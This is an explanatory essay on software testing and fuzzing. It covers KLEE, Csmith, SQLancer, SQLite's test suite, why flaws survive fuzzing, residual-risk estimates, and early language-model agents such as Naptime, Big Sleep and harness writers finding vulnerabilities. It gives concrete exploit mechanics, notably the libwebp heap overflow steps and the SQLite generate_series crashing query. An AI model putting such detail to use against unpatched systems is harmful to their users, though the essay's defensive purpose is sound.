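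Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each Coreutils command. Its tests ran 84.5% of the lines and 76.9% of the branches, compared with 67.7% and 56.5% for the developers' tests. Random tests did worse than the developers' tests on the 15 commands where the researchers tried them, so the number of tests alone does not explain KLEE's lead.

KLEE also found ten bugs, mostly memory errors, three of which had existed since at least 1992. One of those three was in `pr`, which splits a file into pages. When `pr` replaces a tab with spaces, it divides the current position on the line by the tab width and subtracts the remainder from the tab width. With a tab width of 8 and a position of 3, it writes 8 − 3 = 5 spaces. The result can't exceed 8 while the position is positive, so the programmer reserved a buffer for 8 spaces. But backspaces in the file can make the position negative, and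 in C the remainder is then negative too. At position −3, `pr` writes 8 − (−3) = 11 spaces into that buffer.

The coverage comparison makes KLEE look somewhat better than it is. KLEE's search is designed to reach lines that no test has run yet, and a line counts as covered even if the program then prints the wrong answer. Cadar and colleagues acknowledge that KLEE checked mainly for crashes and similar errors, while developers' tests usually check the output.

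### Using a second program as the oracle

Running two programs that should agree can reveal wrong output without anyone having to write down the right answer. Cadar and colleagues compared 67 Coreutils commands with their counterparts in BusyBox, a separate version for small devices. They found that BusyBox's `comm`, which compares two files, could treat different files as identical. Most of the other differences they list were features that BusyBox lacked, so this method reports many differences that aren't bugs when the two programs are not meant to match exactly.

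C compilers are well suited to being tested against one another because they all follow a published standard. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and a bug in one can make a correct program misbehave. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

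The hard part was generating random programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and two correct compilers may handle them differently. Csmith has to avoid all of them, because otherwise a disagreement between compilers would not show that one of them has a bug.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the 79 serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC translated a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger. CompCert, a compiler with much of its code mathematically proven correct, performed best. Csmith found errors in the unproved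 parts, but once these were fixed it found no more wrong translations in six years of processor time.

A majority vote among compilers fails if most of them share a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but they would not have noticed if every compiler tested had done so.

Adding 10,000 random C programs generated by Csmith to GCC's test suite raised its line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%, although Csmith's creators had expected the programs to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests missed. Most of the bugs Csmith found were therefore probably in code that the existing tests already ran, but not with the unusual combinations of language features that Csmith generated.

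### SQLite's test suite

SQLite, a small database engine that most phones and web browsers use, is known for its thorough testing. According to SQLite's testing page, the 2023 release 3.42.0 had about 156,000 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, 590 times as much. The tests take every branch in the core both ways. They also meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a compound check can change the outcome by itself. For `if (a && b)`, that takes three cases: both true, only *a* false and only *b* false. The same standard applies to the most critical aircraft software, and SQLite has met it since August 2009, according to the blogger Vivian Voss.

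The developers also test their tests, using a script that alters the branch instructions in the compiled program one at a time and checks that at least one test fails after each change. Other tests simulate full disks, power cuts and memory shortages.

AFL still found bugs in SQLite quickly. Zalewski (2015), in *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)*, reported about 22 after about thirty minutes of setup. Three were memory errors that could matter where a browser lets websites send queries to SQLite, and he thought the other 19 were less interesting. In November 2018 another team found five vulnerabilities and used them to attack Google's Chrome browser and Home speaker. The abstract of HITB's conference talk *Exploring and Exploiting the SQLite* reports that the same team later found seven more, although Google was already running many fuzzers on SQLite.

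In late 2018, SQLite's developers began using their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, which alters the query and the database file together. It runs at least half a billion test cases a day, and the developers write that bug reports from outside fuzzers have since "all but stopped". However, Google's language-model agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in 2024.

### Checking one row at a time

These fuzzers mostly detect crashes, so they can miss bugs that make a database return the wrong data without crashing. Comparing the answers of different databases helps only a little, because each has its own dialect of the query language SQL. SQLite's test suite compares SQLite's answers with those of four other databases, but only for queries that all of them understand.

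*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (Rigger and Su, 2020) presents SQLancer, a tool that checks whether a database returns a row it should. SQLancer fills a small database with random data, picks one row and generates a random condition. It then works out whether the row meets the condition without using the database, which takes little code. If the row fails, SQLancer changes the condition, for instance by putting NOT in front, so that the row passes. A query with that condition must then return the row, and if the database leaves it out, the database has a bug.

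In one test, a column held 0, 1, 2, 3 and NULL, which is SQL's marker for a missing value. SQLancer picked the NULL row and generated the condition `c0 IS NOT 1`. NULL is not 1, so SQLite should have returned the row, but it left it out. To save time, SQLite had searched an index that omitted NULL rows, wrongly treating the condition as one that NULL could not meet. SQLite's developers rated the bug critical and traced it to 2013.

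Rigger and Su sent 123 reports to the developers of SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL in about three months, and 99 described real, new bugs. Of these, 65 were in SQLite. The row check found 46 of the SQLite bugs, and unexpected error messages revealed most of the rest. SQLite's developers rated 14 as critical, and one bug was 11 years old. The developers also point out that most of the bugs Rigger found are obscure corner cases, and that many were in features they had not yet released. According to *DIRT* (2026), a later paper on database testing, two other oracles from the SQLancer project found another 51 and 77 bugs.

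Few of these bugs are known to be vulnerabilities. Rigger and Su did not investigate their security impact, although one crash in MySQL received a CVE.

### Single cases and general rules

Higher coverage cannot be the main reason automated search finds bugs that the developers' tests miss. KLEE covered more code than the developers' tests, Csmith added almost no coverage to theirs, and SQLancer covered far less, yet all three found bugs.

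| Software | Developers' tests | Automated search | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreutils | 67.7% of lines | 84.5% of lines (KLEE) | 10 |
| GCC | 75.1% of lines | 75.6% of lines (existing tests plus Csmith) | 79 |
| SQLite | 100% of branches in the core | 43.0% of lines (SQLancer) | 65 |

A better explanation is that a handwritten test checks a case someone thought of, while a generator checks a general rule on cases nobody listed. The rule might be that two compilers must agree, or that a certain row must come back. Many of the SQLite bugs needed a combination of unusual features, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than anyone would test by hand. After Rigger and Su removed everything unnecessary, the failing examples averaged fewer than four lines.

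Someone still has to choose the rule an automated tool checks and the range of cases it tries. Csmith generated no text strings or fractional numbers when Yang and colleagues published their results. SQLancer skipped SQLite's `printf` function, which assembles text, because modelling it would have taken too much work.

That function and its relatives contained a vulnerability from October 2000 until July 2022. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while looking for variants of a bug in another program (*Stranger Strings*, 2022). The faulty code calculates how much space a piece of text needs by adding 3 to its length. If the text has 2,147,483,646 characters, the sum overflows and becomes negative. The code treats the negative number as a small size and copies two gigabytes of text into a 70-byte space.

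SQLite's tests had run those lines, but never on text that long. Full branch coverage could not expose the flaw, because the huge input takes no new branch and only repeats a loop billions of times. Trail of Bits says that traditional fuzzers have trouble producing such large inputs. SQLancer would probably have missed the flaw too, even with support for `printf`, because SQLite limits its own text to one gigabyte. The flaw endangered other programs that called the function directly. When the code was new, few computers could have held such a long string, so its author had little reason to consider one.

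### What the developers' tests are for

Developers write tests to keep a program doing what it should, not to find attacks. By that standard, a suite succeeds if it catches a developer's mistake on the day it happens. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, said in a 2019 interview quoted by Willison (2025) that his team spends probably half its time writing tests. He contrasted this with PostgreSQL, whose developers rely on elaborate peer review and leave old code alone if it works. SQLite's smaller team has no such review, but its tests let it change code "fearlessly".

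SQLite's developers see a conflict between MC/DC testing and fuzzing. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should be impossible, in case they are wrong. No test can trigger such a check if the situation really is impossible, so requiring tests to take every branch discourages programmers from adding it. Without the check, nothing stops the damage if the situation turns out to be possible and a fuzzer finds it. SQLite keeps many of these checks by marking them so that the coverage measurement ignores them. Its developers still conclude that MC/DC is good for reliability in normal use and fuzzing for resistance to attack. They say that fuzzing attacks became a concern for them only when AFL appeared in 2014, and that most of the computer time they spend on testing now goes to fuzzing.

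The reply explains AFL's finds well, because most of them came from strange queries that no ordinary user would write. It explains SQLancer's and Csmith's finds less well. A database is supposed to return the right rows and a compiler is supposed to translate valid programs correctly, so these tools found failures of intended behaviour that the test suites had missed.

These findings don't show that the automated tools are better than the suites overall. As with code review, the bugs that a suite catches early are missing from these counts, and nobody in these studies checked how many of them KLEE or SQLancer would have caught. Yang and colleagues say that Csmith is "rather poor" at finding places where a compiler departs from the C standard, which is the main purpose of commercial test suites.

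Developers turn the bugs these tools find into tests of their own. The Coreutils maintainers added versions of KLEE's failing inputs to their test suite, and SQLite's developers do not consider any bug fixed until they have a new test that would expose it.

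## Why do flaws survive years of fuzzing?

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if its harness reaches the faulty code, one of its inputs puts the program into the harmful state, and an oracle detects that state. If any of these can never happen, more fuzzing won't find the flaw. If all three can happen but very rarely happen together, more fuzzing helps, but each further flaw takes far more fuzzing to find than the last.

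### Code that no harness reaches

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes audits of projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. One was GStreamer, which plays and previews media files on many Linux desktops. In December 2024, after seven years of continuous fuzzing, the auditor found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had only two active fuzzing harnesses, which together ran about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. GitHub partly blames false confidence. Developers may assume an enrolled project is protected and stop checking, even if it no longer builds and is not being fuzzed.

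OSS-Fuzz tested Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, with 16 harnesses that reached about 60% coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that used Poppler on Ubuntu, also opened files in DjVu, an old format for scanned pages, using a library that was not part of the OSS-Fuzz build. That library contained a critical flaw that let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a single file.

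Testers can also misjudge which code attackers can reach. Exiv2 reads and writes metadata in photographs, and researchers still reported new vulnerabilities in it after more than three years of continuous fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to testers concentrating on the code that reads files, since that is where a malicious file arrives. But services that convert images or make thumbnails also run the code that writes metadata on files from strangers.

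### Inputs that are too big or too slow

Most fuzzers limit input size because large inputs take longer to run. AFL's limit is 1 MB. CVE-2022-40303, a flaw in the library libxml2, needs an input of more than 2 GB, so fuzzers with such limits can't trigger it or the SQLite text-length flaw that Trail of Bits found.

Time limits also cause fuzzers to miss flaws. Fuzzers typically give each run between 1 and 10 milliseconds. Poppler had a flaw in a 32-bit counter that tracked how many parts of the program were using an object. After 2³² increases, the counter returned to zero, and the program could free an object that was still in use. The demonstration took 12 hours, so an attack was unlikely. But GitHub points out that many vulnerabilities take at least a few seconds to trigger, which is still too long for a typical fuzzing run.

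### Code that runs, but not in the harmful state

Most fuzzers record which steps a run took between points in the code, but not their order. Suppose a program repeatedly returns to a menu and calls either part A or part B. Calling A and then B produces four steps: menu to A, A to menu, menu to B, and B to menu. Calling B and then A produces the same four. If a failure requires calling B first, the fuzzer may discard an input that does this but doesn't yet trigger the failure, because the input adds no new steps.

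Some fuzzers can also record which code ran just before each step, which distinguishes the two orders but creates many more combinations to explore. GitHub's auditor aims for more than 90% coverage by the ordinary measure but considers 60% very good by this stricter one.

A flaw can also depend on one exact value, as the division by zero in the KLEE example did. GitHub describes a similar flaw in a web-server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure. Tools that track comparisons don't help, because the code never compares the critical value with anything. One remedy is to make the fuzzer treat different ranges of a variable as new behaviour, but doing this for every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so somebody has to guess which ones matter. In 2026, a language model found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that also depended on a particular number.

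### Failures that nothing detects

Without a suitable oracle, a fuzzer may trigger a logic flaw without detecting it. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an input that lets a user gain privileges they should not have. Some logic flaws, such as arithmetic errors, are easier to check for. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found an error in how OpenSSL carried digits in long arithmetic. Access rules are harder to check because they differ between programs.

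### The signature that was too long

Network Security Services (NSS) is Mozilla's encryption library. In 2021 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, discovered a memory-safety flaw in it, CVE-2021-43527. The flaw was so simple that the interesting question was why nobody had found it sooner, which makes Ormandy's (2021) account of the case unusual.

A digital signature lets software check who issued a certificate. Before checking one, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte space, which is enough for a signature made with a 16,384-bit key, far larger than the keys people normally use. The code confirmed that the signature was as long as the key required, but not that it would fit. A signature sized for a larger key therefore overwrote whatever came next in memory, including a pointer that NSS used to find the functions it was about to call. An attacker did not need a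 genuine signature, because NSS copied the signature before checking it.

The original code dates from October 2003 and became exploitable when developers reorganised it in June 2012. In 2017 they added support for another type of signature and repeated the mistake. Firefox was not affected, but Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical and named Thunderbird and LibreOffice among the programs that use NSS to verify signatures.

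Ormandy thought Mozilla had done everything right. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and Mozilla also fuzzed it separately. It had an extensive test suite and nightly builds with AddressSanitizer, which easily detects this kind of overflow. A commercial static analysis tool had monitored the code since at least 2008. Google had run its own tests and fuzzers on NSS until 2015, when Chrome still used it.

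The main failure was that Mozilla fuzzed each component separately. One harness gave generated data to the part of NSS that decodes certificates and keys. It could have produced an oversized key, but it discarded each decoded object without using it to verify a signature. The harnesses that did run the verification code used fixed certificates, because they were designed to vary the messages around the certificates.

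The coverage figures did not show this gap because OSS-Fuzz combined the results of all the NSS harnesses. The faulty lines appeared well tested, although no harness that ran them could have generated an oversized signature.

Ormandy also criticises a limit of 10,000 bytes on generated inputs, since NSS itself has no such limit. He recommends raising it to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a server can present when opening a secure connection. The limit was probably not why fuzzing missed this flaw, because a certificate that triggers it needs a key and a signature of just over 2,048 bytes each, which would fit within 10,000 bytes.

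The fuzzer that found the flaw was new in two ways. It recorded the chain of function calls that led to each point in the code, and it split certificates into their component records and recombined them. Ormandy doubts that either idea was necessary and sees no reason a basic fuzzer could not have found the flaw earlier. The case is therefore evidence of how easily a harness can miss a flaw, but little evidence of the limits of fuzzing itself.

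### The image with five tables

The libwebp flaw is better evidence of such limits. Libwebp decodes WebP images in Chrome and many other programs. In September 2023 Google fixed a memory-safety flaw in it, CVE-2023-4863, that attackers were already using. Apple's security team had reported it on 6 September. The next day Apple fixed a flaw in how its own software handled images, which the research group Citizen Lab had found in an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. Ben Hawkes, who reconstructed the WebP flaw in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, thinks the two flaws were probably the same.

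WebP can compress an image with Huffman coding, which represents common values with short patterns of bits and rare values with longer ones. The file lists the length of each pattern. The decoder uses these lists to build five lookup tables, one after another, in a single block of memory. Google's programmers had worked out the largest table that a valid list could produce and reserved exactly enough memory for the worst case.

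As far as Hawkes could establish, their calculation was correct. The mistake was that the decoder wrote entries into a table before it had finished checking that the list was valid. To exploit this, an attacker had to do the following:

1. Supply four valid lists that each produce a table of the maximum size, so that the only space left is the 410 entries reserved for the fifth.
2. Supply an invalid fifth list, with a structure that makes the decoder place entries further along than any valid list could.
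3. Let the decoder write past the end of the block, by as much as 400 bytes in Hawkes's tests, before it reaches the check that would reject the list.

OSS-Fuzz had tested this part of libwebp extensively, and AddressSanitizer reports the error as soon as it happens. But the fuzzers had no way to approach the flaw gradually. Triggering the flaw required four tables to reach their maximum size at once, and coverage feedback does little or nothing to favor inputs that nearly fill a table. A single wrong bit also usually makes the decoder reject the file.

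After the fix, Google released a fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code. Hawkes ran it on the vulnerable version for a while without finding the flaw. A short run proves little, but Hawkes doubts that ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing would find the flaw without a seed file that was already very close to triggering it.

The attackers have not said how they found the flaw, but Hawkes suspects they read the code. A reader would see that the decoder reserves a fixed amount of memory and writes to it without checking the limit, and would then try to work out whether that was safe. Programmers can avoid this mistake. According to msuiche's *Researching BLASTPASS*, the compression library Brotli contains similar code but checks the structure of the list before building the table.

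### Why more computers find few new flaws

If a fuzzer could find a flaw but is unlikely to, the obvious response is to run it on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much this helps by running two fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained at least one known vulnerability each, so they could count how many of these vulnerabilities fuzzing rediscovered.

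They simulated the extra machines. If a fuzzer found a flaw after 60 minutes on one machine, they assumed that two machines would have found it after 30, four after 15, and so on. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

Böhme and Falk found that each time the number of machines doubled, roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities was added. If finding one more in the same time takes twice as many machines, finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many. Code coverage followed the same pattern or grew more slowly. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

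Extra machines helped much more with finding the same flaws faster than with finding new ones. With 512 machines, it took less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. That speedup follows directly from how the machines were simulated, so the real finding is the slow growth in new flaws.

Flaws survive years of fuzzing because some are much harder to trigger than others. If *p* is now the chance that one generated input triggers a particular flaw, the chance of finding it in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for *n* independent readers. This chance stays close to zero while *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*, then climbs towards one. In an invented example, a program has six flaws, each a tenth as likely to be triggered as the one before, and a fuzzer runs a thousand inputs per second.

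| Chance per input | Average time to find the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 3.2 years |

Fuzzing finds two flaws on the first day, and perhaps a third. Using ten times as many machines lets it find roughly one more, whatever the starting number. Böhme and Falk simulated programs with up to a thousand possible discoveries that varied in difficulty in this way, and got curves much like the ones they had measured. The pattern would not hold if all the remaining flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one remained.

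The paper illustrates the growing number of machines needed with the example of Google, which was then fuzzing on about 25,000. Suppose those machines stop finding bugs, and Google then finds five critical bugs in a month by using 100 times as many, or 2.5 million. After Google fixes those bugs, an attacker would need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find another five. The paper adds that an attacker with twice Google's 2.5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one. That seems too low. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 of a bug on average, and 15% looks like the chance of finding one particular bug of the five.

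All of this assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. A better one changes *p*, and one that understands the input format can often trigger a flaw that another fuzzer would hit once in a billion tries. ImageMagick and its offshoot GraphicsMagick, two image-processing programs, show that a period with few new finds can be misleading. Researchers had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and Hanno Böck had observed that the easy finds were gone. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security problems within hours of adding each program, and eventually found more than 425.

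### Estimating what is left

Someone has to decide when to stop fuzzing. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience.

A better method comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good wanted to know how likely the next German naval message was to use a key they had never seen. Their estimate, now called Good–Turing, is

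chance of something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of messages so far and *f*₁ is the number of keys that have appeared exactly once. To see why, pick one of the *n* messages at random and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if no other message used its key, and that is true of *f*₁ messages out of *n*. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests this in a simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared once, so the estimate was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that was not among those seen in the first 2,000.

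In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the same idea to fuzzing, with inputs in place of messages and the paths they take through a program in place of keys. Suppose a fuzzer has run a billion inputs without a crash, and 200 paths have each been taken by exactly one input. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 200 in a billion, or 1 in 5 million. If any crash would count as a new path, a crash can't be more likely than a new path, so 1 in 5 million is also an estimated ceiling on the crash rate.

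For crashes alone, a simpler calculation usually gives a tighter limit. If each input has a chance *p* of causing a crash, the chance of *n* inputs in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After a billion inputs without a crash, a tester can be 95% confident that the true crash rate is no higher than about 3 in a billion, because at any higher rate a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. But a fuzzer running a thousand inputs per second finishes a billion in less than 12 days, and at that speed a rate of 3 in a billion could still mean a crash about every four days on average.

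These estimates can be too high or too low. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the Good–Turing estimate is often too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. One run may reach a thousand new pieces together, and the formula counts them as a thousand separate discoveries. In one example, the first input runs 23 pieces of code, so the estimated probability is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input did, which reduced the typical error to a fifth.

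The more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Both formulas assume that the fuzzer draws every input the same way, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of reaching a particular flaw can rise as it runs. Böhme and Liyanage (2021) warn in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that an engineer who stops when the estimate looks safe might have needed to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer.

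### An attacker does not draw at random

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate would describe only the inputs that this fuzzer tends to generate. Suppose that a program crashes whenever its input begins with a particular eight-byte value. Each input from a fuzzer that picks bytes at random has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, of starting with that value. After a billion clean runs, the tester correctly concludes that the crash rate is below 3 in a billion. But an attacker who reads the code can enter those eight bytes and crash the program on the first try.

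A fuzzer's crash rate is an average over the inputs it might generate, weighted by how often it generates them. But an attacker needs only one bad input and can choose it. If the harness could never produce that input, as with the oversized NSS signature, the input has zero weight in the average, and even a trillion runs without a crash are no evidence that it is safe.

Böhme states that the estimate covers only flaws that the oracle can recognise and the fuzzer can generate, and that it holds only against attackers whose fuzzers and resources are no better than the tester's. It is still useful, because some attackers just run a fuzzer. It does not cover someone who works backwards from the code to the input, as Hawkes did with WebP. Hawkes had the published fix as a guide and a good deal of help from another researcher, and building a file that triggered the flaw took about three working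 days.

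## How do language-model agents search code, and what did the first ones find?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and source code, so they can read a program, as Hawkes did with libwebp, and suggest what might go wrong. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried several ways of using this ability to find flaws. Their models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results are out of date, but Google still uses versions of their methods.

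### Giving a model tools

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some tests, a model received the source code of a small C++ program and had to reply with only an input that would make the program misuse its memory, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests, where the program writes past the end of a buffer. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

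Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought the test format was unrealistically hard. In one example, the program reads a four-byte number, a four-byte text length, and then the text, which it copies into a 32-byte space. GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. The program read the first four As as a length of 1,094,795,585 and rejected the input because the text that followed was far shorter. A correct answer needs four bytes that encode the text's real length, and a person would normally write a line or two of code to produce them.

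Glazunov and Brand therefore built an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools. They called it Project Naptime, because they hoped it would let them take naps while it worked. The model has four tools:

- The code browser shows the source of any function or variable the model asks for, and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python sandbox runs short scripts, which the model can use for calculations or to build an exact input.
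- The debugger runs the program on an input. It can pause at a chosen line and show the values of variables there. The program includes AddressSanitizer, so memory errors stop it at once.
- The reporter ends the attempt. If the model reports success, a separate controller checks that the program really crashes.

The model writes down what it suspects, uses a tool to check, reads the result and decides what to try next. In the tests, each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The researchers had hoped a model would weigh several ideas within one attempt, but this worked poorly, so they ran many separate attempts instead.

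The scores below are averages over all the tasks. In the columns for 20 attempts, a task's best attempt counts.

| Tests | Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
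| Advanced memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of "up to 20x", which compares Meta's original score of 0.05 with Naptime's 1.00 after several attempts. When both setups were given 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo improved fivefold. The gain was smaller on the memory-corruption tests. Those results exclude an accidental shortcut that the researchers found in many of the tasks, where a single unexpected character would crash the program. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Using the tools requires a series of correct steps, which the smaller models in particular struggled to complete.

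These tests were also much easier than real security research. Every program contained a flaw, and the input always arrived in the same way. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that much of an expert's work is deciding where to look and what an attacker can control. They thought such agents would have to improve substantially before making a real difference to researchers' daily work.

### Looking for relatives of an old flaw

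Variant analysis avoids part of that problem. It starts from a flaw developers have already fixed and looks for a similar one elsewhere in the code. This often works because programmers repeat mistakes, as Mozilla's did when they added a second signature type to NSS. Trail of Bits found the SQLite text-length flaw this way.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Google Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Project Zero gives two reasons for concentrating on variants, which are close relatives of flaws that developers have already fixed. Attackers kept exploiting variants, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. A past fix also gives a model something specific to look for, while the instruction "find a vulnerability in this program" barely narrows the search.

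The team chose SQLite for its first large trial on real software, partly because a contestant in a government AI competition had recently found a less serious bug there. They collected recent commits and removed trivial ones. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the commit message and the changed lines, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

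### The SQLite find

In early October 2024, the team reported a memory-safety flaw that the agent had found in `generate_series`, an extension that produces numbers as rows in a table. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` produces the numbers 1 to 10 in steps of 1. The table also has columns for the start, stop and step values, numbered 1, 2 and 3.

When a query sets a condition on one of these columns, SQLite passes the column's number to a function called `seriesBestIndex`. The function subtracts 1 to get a position in an array:

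```c
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );
...
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

This gives positions 0, 1 and 2. But a query can also set a condition on the rowid, a number that identifies each row. The rowid isn't an ordinary column, so SQLite gives it the column number −1, a sentinel value (a number reserved for a special meaning). The function did not handle this case, so it calculated −1 − 1 = −2 and wrote to memory two places before the start of the array.

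In the build that Google tested, that write damaged a pointer the function was about to reuse, so an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw. The `assert` line would have stopped the program first, but ordinary releases of SQLite omit such checks. The researchers had given the agent a debugging build that included them. SQLite's developers had therefore already written the oracle, but they lacked an input that would trigger it.

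The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found one as follows:

1. It started from a large commit that changed how SQLite handles conditions on virtual tables, which are tables whose contents come from program code. It guessed that something in this area might still be wrong and read the functions involved.
2. It adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The test failed with the message "no such module: tcl", because it needed an extension missing from this build.
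3. The agent recognised that it still needed a virtual table, but one that this build included. It searched the source code, found several and picked `generate_series`.
4. It wrote a query using that table. The program crashed, although in `seriesBestIndex` and not in the functions the agent had suspected.
5. The agent then worked out that a column number of −1 would cause the crash, and that a condition on the rowid would supply it. It wrote this query:

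```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

6. The query triggered the assertion, and the agent reported the crash with an explanation of its cause.

The agent's original suspicion was vague, and the flaw it found was only loosely related to the commit it started from. Project Zero's researchers compare this to their own work, where studying one bug often leads to another. The agent's advantage over them was its knowledge of SQLite. In other runs, it often used `generate_series` immediately, without looking up which virtual tables were available. It also mixed up the numbers of the stop and step columns when explaining the crash, but this did not affect the result.

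SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The flaw was too new to have survived decades of review, or even months of use, but SQLite's tests and fuzzers had missed it.

### Why the fuzzers had missed it

The harness that OSS-Fuzz used for SQLite did not include the `generate_series` extension, and another harness contained an older version of the function that lacked the error. Few people seem to have used the configuration for fuzzing the program that Big Sleep tested. Fuzzers therefore missed the flaw mainly because they did not reach the faulty code, as with Mozilla's signature flaw.

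Project Zero also tested whether AFL would find the flaw if it could reach it. The researchers used the right program and seeds that contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. They then tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the words to AFL's dictionary. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only from a seed that was already very close to the crashing query. Coverage gave it little guidance because the same lines run for a condition on the start column as for one on the rowid.

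AFL was a weak baseline, as Project Zero admits. It mostly changes bytes without regard to grammar, and SQLite rejects most of the altered queries before running them. A generator that knows SQL's grammar, such as SQLancer, produces far fewer invalid queries. If it also knew about `generate_series` and rowids, it would probably soon produce the combination that triggers the bug. In 2024, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as its agent.

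### Letting a model write the harness

Many flaws survive because no harness reaches them, so models can also be used to write harnesses for a fuzzer to run. Google's OSS-Fuzz team began trying this in 2023. In an early test, a model wrote a harness for OpenSSL that rediscovered a known flaw, CVE-2022-3602, in code that no harness had reached before. Google (2023) also reports good results on tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files. Getting the same results by hand would have taken at least a day, and doing so for every OSS-Fuzz project would have taken several years.

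At first the model only drafted a harness and corrected it until it compiled. By late 2024 it could also run the harness, fix obvious mistakes, fuzz for longer and examine crashes to find their cause. It worked better when its prompt included more material from the project, such as definitions, existing tests and calls to the target function. According to Google (2024), the new harnesses increased coverage in 272 projects and reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

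With these harnesses, the fuzzers found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. SC Media reports that most were reads past the end of a block of memory, and that all 26 were found using code-bison, an early Google model for programming. One was the twenty-year-old OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2024-9143. It involved writing outside a block of memory, which could crash a program or possibly let an attacker run code, but its severity score was only 4.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News.

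Google said that no existing harness could have found the OpenSSL flaw, but that doesn't rule out that people could have written one. The model saved the labour of writing it, and ordinary fuzzing then found the flaw. Still, people had years to write that harness, and a strong reason to do so after Heartbleed.

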